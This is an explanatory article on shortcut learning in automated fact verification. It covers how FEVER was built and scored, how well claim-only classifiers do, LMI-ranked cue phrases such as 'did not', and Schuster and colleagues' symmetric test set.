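# Shortcut learning in automated fact verification: what adversarial and multi-hop versions of FEVER show

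## What is a claim verifier meant to do, and what counts as a shortcut?

Automated fact verification is the task of deciding by computer whether a text supports a factual statement. A model for this task, a *claim verifier*, takes a claim (one short sentence, such as "Shakira is Canadian") and some evidence, usually a few sentences from a reference work, and outputs one of three labels: SUPPORTS if the evidence supports the claim, REFUTES if it contradicts the claim, and NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI) if it does not settle the matter. Working fact-checking systems include other steps. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification.

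Much of the research uses one dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which dates from 2018. Liu and colleagues still count it among the most widely studied benchmarks in the field. Models trained on FEVER can often choose the right label from the claim's wording alone, without using the evidence. Whether that matters depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, which in turn depends on how people built it and how they score it.

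### The dataset

Earlier collections of checked claims were small, and those with usable evidence had a few hundred claims at most. To get enough examples to train neural networks, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people write 185,445 claims for *FEVER*. Fifty annotators did the work in two stages.

In the first stage, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, taken from a June 2017 snapshot, and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. The annotator also saw the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to, which allowed slightly richer claims. For example, an annotator who saw a sentence listing India's neighbours and the opening sentence of the page on China could write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country. The annotators then wrote altered versions of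 their claims, which supplied FEVER with false and uncheckable ones.

In the second stage, annotators labelled the claims. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. For SUPPORTS and REFUTES they also selected the sentences that justified the label, the *gold evidence*, and they could record several alternative sets, each sufficient by itself. Thorne and colleagues instructed them to judge from the selected sentences without using their own knowledge of the world, and meant this strictly. For the Shakira claim, Wikipedia's sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" looks like a refutation, but people can hold two citizenships, so the recommended label is NEI. Similarly, the labels are SUPPORTS and REFUTES rather than TRUE and FALSE because they describe how a claim relates to Wikipedia, which is one source among many.

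The labels are fairly reliable. When five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gold evidence is incomplete. For a sample of claims, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia for evidence with no suggested time limit, and the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of what the experts found.

The training set has 145,449 claims, split unevenly into 80,035 SUPPORTS, 29,775 REFUTES and 35,639 NEI. The development and test sets have equal numbers of each label, so a model that guesses at random should score about 33%. Training and test claims come from separate sets of pages.

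### The pipeline and its two scores

A FEVER system starts with a claim and the whole of Wikipedia. Most systems then reach a label in three steps, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020). Document retrieval finds pages likely to be relevant to the claim. Sentence selection picks a few sentences from those pages. Classification takes the claim and the selected sentences and outputs the label. Only the last step is a claim verifier in the sense above.

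Errors in retrieving evidence carry through to the verifier. The first FEVER system, by Thorne and colleagues, kept the five pages whose words best matched the claim, then the five best-matching sentences from those pages. Among development set claims with gold evidence, the five pages contained all the evidence needed for 55%, and the five sentences did for 44%. Researchers who want to study the verifier alone therefore often give it the gold evidence directly. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so researchers have to find a substitute, such as a sentence from the page closest to the claim.

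Two scores are in common use. *Label accuracy* is the share of claims that receive the correct label, whatever evidence the system found. The *FEVER score* is stricter. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, the report on a competition among 23 teams, define it as label accuracy with a condition: for SUPPORTS and REFUTES, the system must also return at least one complete set of gold evidence. In symbols, with $y_i$ the correct label of claim $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\hat{E}_i$ the returned sentences:

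$$\text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = \text{NEI, or } E \subseteq \hat{E}_i \text{ for some gold set } E\,]$$

Take the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA". The correct label is SUPPORTS, and the gold evidence is a pair of sentences from different pages. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other describes that county as the most populous in the country. Different outputs earn different credit:

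| Output of the system | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS, with both sentences | 1 | 1 |
| SUPPORTS, with both sentences and three irrelevant ones | 1 | 1 |
| SUPPORTS, with the sentence about the riots only | 1 | 0 |
| SUPPORTS, with no relevant sentence | 1 | 0 |
| REFUTES, with both sentences | 0 | 0 |

Label accuracy gives full marks to a system that never found out which county is the largest. The FEVER score withholds them, and the difference can be big: in the competition the first FEVER system had a label accuracy of 48.84% and a FEVER score of 27.45%, while the winning entry had 68.21% and 64.21%. (Some of the lost credit is undeserved. Of 961 answers by the first system that the scoring counted as errors, 22% came with valid evidence that the annotators had missed.)

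But the FEVER score does not show that the verifier used the evidence, because it checks the sentences and the label separately. A system could retrieve both sentences about Los Angeles, ignore them, pick SUPPORTS based on the claim's wording, and get full credit on both measures. And since NEI claims need no evidence, a system that answers NEI every time scores 33.33% on both.

### How much evidence a claim needs

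Most FEVER claims need very little evidence. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that 83.2% require only one sentence, compared with 24.8% in its own collection of claims by politicians and other public figures. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 87% of FEVER claims require information from a single Wikipedia article. Both figures are consistent with the original counts by Thorne and colleagues, who found that 16.82% of claims combine several sentences and 12.15% draw on several pages.

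Other counts put the share of multi-sentence claims higher. *Answering while Summarizing* (2019) reports that 27.3% of the claims with a label other than NEI have more than one evidence sentence. *Topic-Aware Evidence Reasoning and Stance-Aware Aggregation for Fact Verification* (2021) counts 78,838 training claims with a single piece of evidence and 30,972 with several, so 28% have several. Part of the gap probably comes from different denominators. If the 16.82% covers all 185,445 claims, including NEI, it equals about 23% of the claims that have evidence. The rest of the gap may come from claims with several alternative sentences, any one of which would be enough. On every count, a single sentence is enough for at least seven in ten of the claims that can be settled from Wikipedia.

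Checking many FEVER claims is close to a lookup. For example, the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" is checked against a sentence that places the character Rogue in American comic books, so one word decides the label. A high score on FEVER is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine facts, even if the model uses no shortcuts.

### Why the label belongs to the pair

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, illustrate the role of evidence with the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title". Simona Halep, a Romanian tennis player, won the women's singles at Wimbledon in July 2019. A verifier given her up-to-date Wikipedia page should have answered SUPPORTS before that win and REFUTES once editors had added it to the page. Given only a paragraph about her childhood, it should answer NEI at any date. The claim's wording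 is the same each time, so a rule that uses only the wording cannot be right in all of these cases.

REFUTES is therefore still the wrong answer when the claim is checked against FEVER's June 2017 snapshot of Wikipedia, even though everyone who follows tennis knows the claim is false. This makes sense because a verifier is useful mainly for claims whose truth is not yet common knowledge or has just changed, and for those it has only the evidence to go on.

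### Shortcuts, artefacts and distribution shift

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word *shortcut* for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their simplest demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the experimenters moved the shapes, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify them by position. That rule fit all the training pictures, and no test on pictures with the same layout could have exposed it.

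Position counts as a shortcut and shape as the proper solution only because people wanted a classifier of shapes. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. For FEVER, the instructions to annotators make it clear enough that the intended skill is judging the claim by the evidence. A shortcut is then any rule that works on FEVER's own data without using that skill.

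An *annotation artefact* is one thing that makes such a rule possible. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied a neighbouring task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label. They often used negation for contradictions, and general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" for sentences that followed. (The sample answer in their instructions contained both words.) These habits predict the label. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, an artefact doesn't make any individual example incorrect. The fault is in the sample as a whole, so checking labels one by one will not find it.

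An artefact is a pattern in a dataset, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Finding a strong artefact in a dataset therefore does not show that a particular model uses it.

Researchers usually change the data to find out what a model relies on. *Distribution shift* is the general name for any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is tested on. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies shifts by whether they affect $p(x)$, the mix of inputs $x$; $p(y \mid x)$, the way labels $y$ depend on inputs; or both. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the two best-known special cases. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change while $p(x \mid y)$, the kind of input found under each label, stays fixed. FEVER has a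 mild label shift because the organisers balanced the test set by discarding surplus claims at random. Random discarding leaves any link between wording and label largely intact, so the standard test cannot reveal a model that depends on that link.

For a claim verifier the input has two parts, a claim $c$ and evidence $e$. A model that uses only the claim can at best learn

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{e} p(y \mid c, e)\, p(e \mid c).$$

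The first factor in the sum is the intended skill, and it should hold everywhere. The second describes which evidence happens to accompany which claim, and it can change overnight, as it did for Halep. A test that pairs familiar claims with new evidence is therefore a covariate shift for a model that compares the two, but for a model that looks only at the claim, the relation it learned between claims and labels no longer holds.

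### Three ways to be right without the evidence

Suppose the evidence is Halep's current Wikipedia page, so the right label for the claim about Wimbledon is REFUTES. A verifier could output REFUTES while ignoring the page, for any of three reasons.

A verifier might give the right label without using the evidence. It might respond to an annotation artefact. Schuster and colleagues found that the words "failed to" occur mostly under REFUTES in FEVER's training claims, so a model can often predict that label from those two words alone. It might also rely on a fact learned from other text during training, such as a record of the 2019 final. Or it might guess, since a random choice among three labels is right a third of the time.

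These two shortcuts need different tests. Replacing Halep's page with its 2018 version changes the correct label to SUPPORTS. The model that reacts to the artefact "failed to" and the model that relies on the stored fact both still answer REFUTES, so this test shows that neither uses the evidence, but not which shortcut each one uses. Keeping the current page and changing the claim to "Halep won a Wimbledon title" removes the artefact, while the stored fact still gives the right answer. Replacing Halep with an invented player keeps the artefact but leaves the model with no relevant stored fact.

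Lucky guesses can't be detected from a single answer, only from average accuracy. If a model has some basis for its label on a share $k$ of the claims, always labels those correctly, and guesses evenly among the three labels on the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/3$. An accuracy of 60% would then mean that the model had a basis for its label on only 40% of the claims. Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the claims, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, far above chance. They suspected that it relied on both artefacts and stored facts.

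It is not always clear whether using stored facts counts as a shortcut. FEVER contains the claim that a man named Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence against it is that he belonged to a street gang with roots in South Central Los Angeles. Refuting the claim from this evidence requires knowing that Los Angeles is not in Cuba. Schuster and colleagues accept this sort of knowledge, as long as the model reasons from the evidence it has. Using stored knowledge to interpret the evidence is part of the task, but using it in place of the evidence is a shortcut. A correct label does not show which of these the model did.

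## How often can a model label FEVER claims correctly without seeing the evidence?

A claim-only classifier measures how well FEVER's labels can be predicted from the claims alone. Researchers train and test it like an ordinary claim verifier, but without the evidence. A neural network turns the claim into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a probability for each label. Any accuracy above chance must come from the claim's wording or from something the network learned before it was trained on FEVER.

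The classifier with which Schuster and colleagues reached 61.7% was BERT, a language model whose earlier training text included Wikipedia. They chose its settings on a fifth of the training claims, retrained it on all of them, and scored it on the development set because the test labels are hidden. Their comparison includes two systems that do use evidence:

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy on three labels |
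|---|---|---|
| Always the same label | none | 33.3% |
| Decomposable attention | claim and evidence | 52.1% |
| NSMN | claim and evidence | 69.7% |
| InferSent, random word vectors | claim only | 54.1% |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | claim only | 57.3% |
| BERT | claim only | 61.7% |

NSMN, the leading evidence-aware system from the 2018 FEVER competition, scored only 8 points higher than BERT without evidence. Decomposable attention, the verifier in the first FEVER system, scored almost 10 points lower than the same BERT model.

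These gaps make evidence look less useful than it is. The 52.1% matches the score Thorne and colleagues reported for their whole pipeline, which often retrieved the wrong sentences. The same verifier reached 80.8% when they gave it gold evidence. NSMN's 69.7% is presumably a pipeline score too, so the 8-point gap combines the accuracy gained from evidence with the accuracy lost when the pipeline fails to find it.

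Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, made a cleaner comparison by training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, once on claims alone and once on claims with evidence. For NEI claims, they used random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page as evidence. RoBERTa scored 61.5% without evidence and 88.9% with it. When they dropped the NEI claims and kept two labels, it scored 79.1% without evidence and 92.2% with it. The claim alone therefore yields about half of the improvement over chance with three labels, where chance is about 33% (28 of 56 points), and about 70% with two, where chance is 50% (29 of 42 points).

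NEI is probably harder to guess than the other labels because it depends on what Wikipedia leaves out, and the claim's wording gives few clues about that. In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2020) trained another claim-only BERT. It labelled 57% of claims correctly overall, including 67% of the SUPPORTS claims, 55% of the REFUTES claims and 49% of the NEI claims.

### Finding the give-away phrases

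One way to look for cues is to compute $p(l \mid w)$, the share of phrase $w$'s occurrences that fall under label $l$, but rare phrases get extreme values by chance. A phrase that occurs once has a share of 100% for its label, yet it gives a classifier little help.

Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked phrases by *Local Mutual Information* (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot \log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

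They counted sequences of words, mostly pairs (bigrams). If $|D|$ is the number of occurrences of all such sequences in the dataset, the terms are:

- $p(w,l) = \text{count}(w,l)/|D|$, which says how common the phrase is under the label
- $p(l \mid w) = \text{count}(w,l)/\text{count}(w)$, the share described above
- $p(l) = \text{count}(l)/|D|$, the share of all occurrences that fall under the label

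The logarithm is zero if the phrase has no link with the label and positive if the phrase favours it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 bigram occurrences, 200,000 of them in REFUTES claims, so $p(l) = 0.2$. An invented phrase, "declined to", occurs 500 times, 400 of them under REFUTES. Then $p(w,l) = 0.0004$ and $p(l \mid w) = 0.8$. With natural logarithms, LMI is $0.0004 \times \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 0.000555$, or 555 millionths. Here it is next to two other phrases, also with invented counts:

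| Phrase | Occurrences | Under REFUTES | $p(l \mid w)$ | LMI (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "declined to" | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 555 |
| "banjo recital" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 |
| "in the" | 10,000 | 2,100 | 0.21 | 102 |

Ranking phrases by $p(l \mid w)$, the probability of the label given the phrase, would put "banjo recital" first, and ranking them by frequency would put "in the" first. Local mutual information (LMI) puts "declined to" first, and of the three phrases, only that one would help a classifier much.

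For the real data, Schuster and colleagues list the ten highest-ranked bigrams for each label. A selection:

| Label | Phrase | LMI, training | $p(l \mid w)$, training | LMI, development | $p(l \mid w)$, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | did not | 1478 | 0.83 | 1038 | 0.90 |
| REFUTES | yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 743 | 0.96 |
| REFUTES | does not | 680 | 0.78 | 243 | 0.68 |
| REFUTES | refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 679 | 0.97 |
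| REFUTES | failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 220 | 0.96 |
| SUPPORTS | united states | 271 | 0.64 | 268 | 0.44 |
| SUPPORTS | least one | 269 | 0.90 | 267 | 0.77 |
| SUPPORTS | person who | 162 | 0.90 | 135 | 0.61 |
| NEI | worked with | 221 | 0.40 | 129 | 0.56 |
| NEI | award winning | 98 | 0.52 | 208 | 0.79 |
| NEI | will ferrell | 79 | 0.46 | absent | absent |

Most of the REFUTES cues look even stronger in the development set, but much of the increase comes from the change in label balance. REFUTES makes up 20% of the training claims and a third of the development claims. If "did not" occurred at the same rate under each label in both sets, rebalancing alone would raise the share of "did not" claims labeled REFUTES from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.93. The observed share is 0.90. Rebalancing also makes the SUPPORTS cues look weaker, because SUPPORTS falls from 55% of the claims to a third.

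The NEI cues are weaker and less stable. Three of the top ten are names (Will Ferrell, Wyatt Earp and Tim Rice) that do not occur in the development claims. Since the splits share no source pages, a cue tied to one person in one split tends not to appear in another.

Schuster and colleagues searched the development set for the 1,000 top-ranked bigrams and estimated that 34.3% of REFUTES claims, 32.8% of SUPPORTS claims and 16.2% of NEI claims are potentially biased. A classifier that got exactly those claims right and guessed on the rest would score roughly 52%. That is well below BERT's 61.7%, so BERT probably used something besides these bigrams.

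### Where the phrases come from

FEVER's annotators started from a true claim and altered it in up to six ways. They could rephrase it, negate it, make it more general, make it more specific, or replace part of it with something similar or dissimilar. Several of these changes largely determine the label in advance. Negating a true claim makes it false, while making it more general keeps it true. In the guidelines' examples, the negation of "Barack Obama toured the UK" says that he has never been to the UK, and the more general version says that he visited a country in the EU.

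This explains why negation predicts REFUTES. Negative claims can be true, but the annotators' source sentences mostly recorded what people and things had done, so negating them mostly produced false claims. The phrases "at least one" and "person who" seem to come from generalising claims, but this is a guess based only on their wording.

Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem because, in trials, most annotators had difficulty negating a claim except by adding "not". They gave annotators more examples and changed the annotation software to highlight altered claims containing "not". The final data suggest that this had limited success. "Did not" is still the strongest cue, and "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" all negate a claim without using the highlighted word. The software change may even have encouraged these phrases, but only a comparison with claims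 written before the change could show whether it did.

### Why ordinary training picks them up

Standard training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, which for each example is $-\log$ of the probability it gives the correct label. For the training claims that contain "did not", we can simplify by counting only two outcomes, REFUTES or any other label.

A model that has learned only the overall proportions gives REFUTES a probability of about 0.205. Its average loss on these claims is

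$$-0.83\ln(0.205) - 0.17\ln(0.795) \approx 1.35.$$

If it learns to answer REFUTES with probability 0.83 whenever it sees "did not", the average falls to

$$-0.83\ln(0.83) - 0.17\ln(0.17) \approx 0.46.$$

So one rule about two adjacent words removes two thirds of the loss on these claims without using the evidence. A phrase's LMI, summed over the labels, equals its frequency times the average drop in loss from such a rule. The phrases with the highest LMI are therefore roughly the ones that can reduce the training loss most.

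Cues such as "did not" are also easy to detect. A network only has to recognize a word pair to use this cue, whereas using the evidence requires matching names and descriptions across two texts and working out whether both statements can be true. The network can learn the cue early in training. After that, claims containing it contribute little loss, so they do less to train the network to compare claims with evidence.

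The usual procedure doesn't correct this, because researchers choose between versions of a model by accuracy on the development set, where the cues work about as well as in training. Schuster and colleagues measured the correlation between $p(l \mid w)$ in the two sets for the strongest REFUTES and SUPPORTS bigrams. It was between 0.5 and 0.8 for the top 50 to 100, and dropped off at around rank 400. Other things being equal, a model that relies on the top cues will score higher on the development set than one that ignores them.

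A model that has the evidence can still reduce its loss further by using it, because "did not" predicts the wrong label for 17% of the training claims that contain it, and most claims contain no strong cue. How much the model uses the evidence has to be tested.

### Stored facts as a rival explanation

Maybe the claim-only classifiers did well because they had stored the relevant facts. Many FEVER claims concern well-known people and places, and BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which FEVER's annotators used to label the claims.

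Schuster and colleagues tested whether claim-only classifiers rely on world knowledge by training InferSent, an older sentence classifier, from scratch. InferSent represents each word as a vector. One version used GloVe vectors, which are computed from large amounts of text and reflect some facts about the world, and the other used random vectors. The GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random version 54.1%. Without any outside knowledge, the random version still beat chance by 21 points, compared with 24 for the GloVe version. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeed.

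This is convincing for InferSent but less so for BERT. GloVe vectors contain far fewer retrievable facts than BERT does, so the 3.2-point difference sets no upper limit on how much BERT gains from stored facts. BERT's further 4.4 points could come from facts or from better handling of word order and syntax. The 3.2-point difference is also not purely due to facts, because vectors computed from text place "refused" near "declined", which helps a classifier recognise a cue that is worded differently.

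Lee and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a language model to check claims from memory. Their system hides the last named entity in a claim, has BERT fill the gap, and compares the completed sentence with the claim. For "Kuching is the capital of ...", BERT correctly supplied "Sarawak". For "Tim Roth was born in ...", it supplied "London", where the claim had the year 1961. The system scored 49%, compared with 57% for their ordinary claim-only BERT. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about three quarters of all claims SUPPORTS.

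Stored facts alone can therefore raise accuracy well above chance, although this method of querying BERT is crude and may miss much of what it stores. But 49% is also lower than InferSent's accuracy with random vectors, which suggests that, for models of that generation, a claim's wording predicted its label better than stored facts did. These results don't justify the same conclusion about much larger models that store far more facts.

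### The same test on other datasets

Claim-only classifiers come from natural language inference, where each example pairs a *premise* with a *hypothesis* that may or may not follow from it. The equivalent test there shows the classifier only the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple text classifier correctly labeled 67% of SNLI, the Stanford collection built on photo captions, and about 53% of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text. Guessing the most common label gives about 35%.

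Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran InferSent on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. On six, it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Schuster and colleagues used the same classifier on FEVER, so the results can be compared fairly directly. With GloVe vectors, InferSent scored 35 points above the baseline on SNLI, 24 on FEVER and 20 on MultiNLI. In all three datasets, people wrote new sentences with a relation to an existing text in mind. On four datasets where people only judged existing pairs, or where software generated the pairs, InferSent did no better than the baseline.

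Cues can also come from sources other than human authors. In one dataset, software replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements tended to produce bad grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as not following, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled as following. In another dataset, the hypotheses stated properties of things, and the classifier could distinguish statements likely to be true, such as "Experts were sentient", from unlikely ones, such as "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues treat the second case as a different kind of bias, because the regularity holds in the world and not just in the dataset.

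Data written by language models is even easier to label without the premise, at least without filtering. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, typically to contradict what the people in the premise were doing. Hypothesis-only models are still a standard diagnostic, used for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

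Real-world claims also contain cues to their labels. Thorne and Vlachos ran their RoBERTa comparison on MultiFC, a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking websites, and on LIAR-Plus, which consists of claims checked by the website PolitiFact. RoBERTa scored higher with the claim alone than with the accompanying text every time. The scores were 46.0% versus 44.8% on MultiFC and 28.7% versus 20.5% on LIAR-Plus, or 72.6% versus 70.5% with the LIAR-Plus labels merged into true and false. The absolute scores are not comparable with FEVER's because the label sets differ.

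Thorne and Vlachos explain that the second text in these datasets is not really evidence, so a model loses little by ignoring it. They also consider FEVER's cues more troubling because they come from annotators' habits, whereas the cues in the other two reflect political viewpoints. That distinction seems right, but a verifier that judges a statement by its political slant also fails to check whether it is true.

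The MultiFC result conflicts with *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, which found significant gains from encoding evidence. Its model learned to rank the evidence pages while predicting the label, so it may have made better use of them than RoBERTa did. The gains may also have come from evidence that gives away the verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) identifies snippets in MultiFC that come from the fact-checkers' own articles, or from other sites repeating their verdict. A gain from reading those would not show that a model can weigh evidence.

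### From the dataset to the model

A claim-only classifier has to rely on cues in the claim, but a verifier that is given evidence can use the evidence as well. The claim-only results therefore don't establish that verifiers trained on FEVER ignore the evidence.

RoBERTa's scores show that it used the evidence sentences for some claims. If a model can score at most about 61.5% from a claim's wording alone, at least 27 of RoBERTa's 88.9 points depended on the evidence. The scores don't show whether it relied on the wording cue or the evidence for the other claims, where both point to the same label.

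The same dispute arose in natural language inference. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. One model that used both the premise and the hypothesis scored 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues inferred that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would score close to zero on the hard examples, so 69.4% is also evidence that the model used the premise.

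Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took examples that a model could label without the premise and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, they kept the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert but changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. RoBERTa gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, but in only 42% of cases when a neutral hypothesis was changed to one that follows from the premise. Their title is therefore a little too strong, but the models clearly didn't depend on the hypothesis alone.

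Results on other datasets are less reassuring. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the premise with one from a random other example, which should nearly always make the relation neutral. They counted how often a model gave up its original, non-neutral answer. Models trained on MultiNLI did so in only 47% to 82% of cases. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models given part of the input beat the baseline by even more than on MultiNLI, yet models with the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Strong cues in the data were thus a poor guide to whether a model relied on them. (A high score on this test isn't conclusive either, since a model that merely checks for shared words would pass.)

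In the corresponding experiment for FEVER, the claim stays the same and the evidence is replaced, as with Halep's Wikipedia page. Schuster and colleagues wrote new evidence for this when they built their symmetric test set.

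## What happens when the claim's wording no longer predicts the label?

The symmetric test set consists of groups of four claim-evidence pairs, with each group built from one ordinary FEVER pair. In one original pair, the claim is that the basketball player Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. According to the evidence, he played for them for 13 seasons, so the label is REFUTES.

Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair with the same label and the contrary facts. The new claim is that Johnson did play for the Lakers, and according to the new evidence he only ever played for the Giants, which makes this a REFUTES pair too. They then crossed the old sentences with the new ones, which gave two more pairs with the opposite label:

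| Pair | Evidence | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | REFUTES |
| Written | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | REFUTES |
| Crossed | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | SUPPORTS |
| Crossed | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | SUPPORTS |

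The sentence about the Giants is false, but a verifier must still judge the claim by it. "Did not" is the strongest REFUTES cue in FEVER's training claims, but here it occurs once under each label. Every other phrase in the four pairs' claims and evidence also occurs equally often under both labels, so each phrase has a $p(l \mid w)$ of 0.5 and an LMI of zero.

Schuster and colleagues did this for 239 originals, 99 labelled SUPPORTS and 140 labelled REFUTES, which makes 956 pairs. They left out NEI because such pairs are easy to produce. They drew the originals at random from those that NSMN, the winner of the 2018 competition, had labelled correctly. They wanted to measure the drop on the new pairs, not to collect examples that were already hard for the best system. NSMN's accuracy on the originals is 100% because of this selection.

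Two people then labelled a random 285 of the pairs and could also answer NEI. They agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88), and they flagged typos or small grammatical errors in 2%. A perfect verifier should therefore score around 94%. All the vocabulary of the new sentences already occurs in FEVER, so unfamiliar words are not a problem.

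### What a classifier scores if it ignores the evidence

A claim-only classifier always gives the same answer to the same claim. In the full set, each claim occurs twice with opposite labels, so the classifier is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, whatever it has learned about give-away phrases or the claim's subject. If it sometimes answers NEI, it scores lower, because NEI is never correct here. The same argument applies to a classifier that receives only the evidence.

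The level is different if the score covers only the three new pairs in each group. Let $q$ be the claim-only classifier's accuracy on the original pairs, and suppose the classifier always answers SUPPORTS or REFUTES.

- The new claim occurs twice, once with each label, so the classifier gets exactly one of these two pairs right.
- The old claim occurs once, with the opposite of its original label. The classifier gets this pair right only if it got the original wrong, which happens for a share $1-q$ of the groups.

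Its expected accuracy on the three new pairs is therefore

$$\frac{1 + (1-q)}{3} = \frac{2-q}{3}.$$

A claim-only classifier that labels half of the original pairs correctly scores 50% on the new pairs, and one that labels all of the originals correctly scores 33.3%. The claim-only RoBERTa that Thorne and Vlachos trained on two labels had an accuracy of 79.1% on FEVER, and a classifier that did equally well on these originals would score about 40% on the new pairs. The better a classifier has learned FEVER's cues, the worse it does, because in the new pairs the original claims appear only with the opposite label to the one their cues suggest.

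So it matters which pairs the published scores cover, and the original paper is a little ambiguous about this. Its introduction gives NSMN's score as accuracy on the symmetric test set, which suggests all 956 pairs, but its results table labels the column as generated pairs. Schmaltz and Beam (2020) tested their own verifier on the same data in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, and they list the published BERT score with 717 examples, which is three times 239. Schuster and colleagues also call the column "Symmetric (generated)" in the notes they published with the data. The scores almost certainly cover the 717 new pairs, so the relevant level is $(2-q)/3$, not 50%.

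If NSMN's 58.7% covered all 956 pairs, it would include 239 that NSMN was guaranteed to label correctly, and NSMN would have been right on only 45% of the new pairs.

### How far the scores fell

Schuster and colleagues tested three verifiers trained on FEVER: NSMN as its developers had released it, a BERT model, and ESIM, an older network for comparing two sentences on which NSMN is based. The FEVER column covers only the SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims of the development set:

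| Verifier | FEVER development set | New symmetric pairs | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

BERT's lead over NSMN on FEVER disappears on the new pairs. But the differences among the three scores in the second column mean little, because a score near 58% on 717 examples has a standard error of almost 2 points.

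The size of the fall is more secure. When Schuster and colleagues trained BERT five more times with different random seeds, it averaged 57.5% on the new pairs. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, also averaged five runs and got 57.9%. (Both teams raised the score by a few points with training methods meant to weaken the cues.)

When a model is suspected of ignoring the evidence, its 58% should be compared with the score it would get by ignoring the evidence, rather than with guessing. This comparison is clearest for NSMN, because its $q$ is known to be 1. NSMN would have scored 33.3% on the new pairs if it had ignored the evidence. It scored 58.7%, so the evidence did affect many of its answers. But it had labelled all the original pairs correctly, and if it had done so by comparing claim and evidence, it should have kept most of that accuracy on the new pairs.

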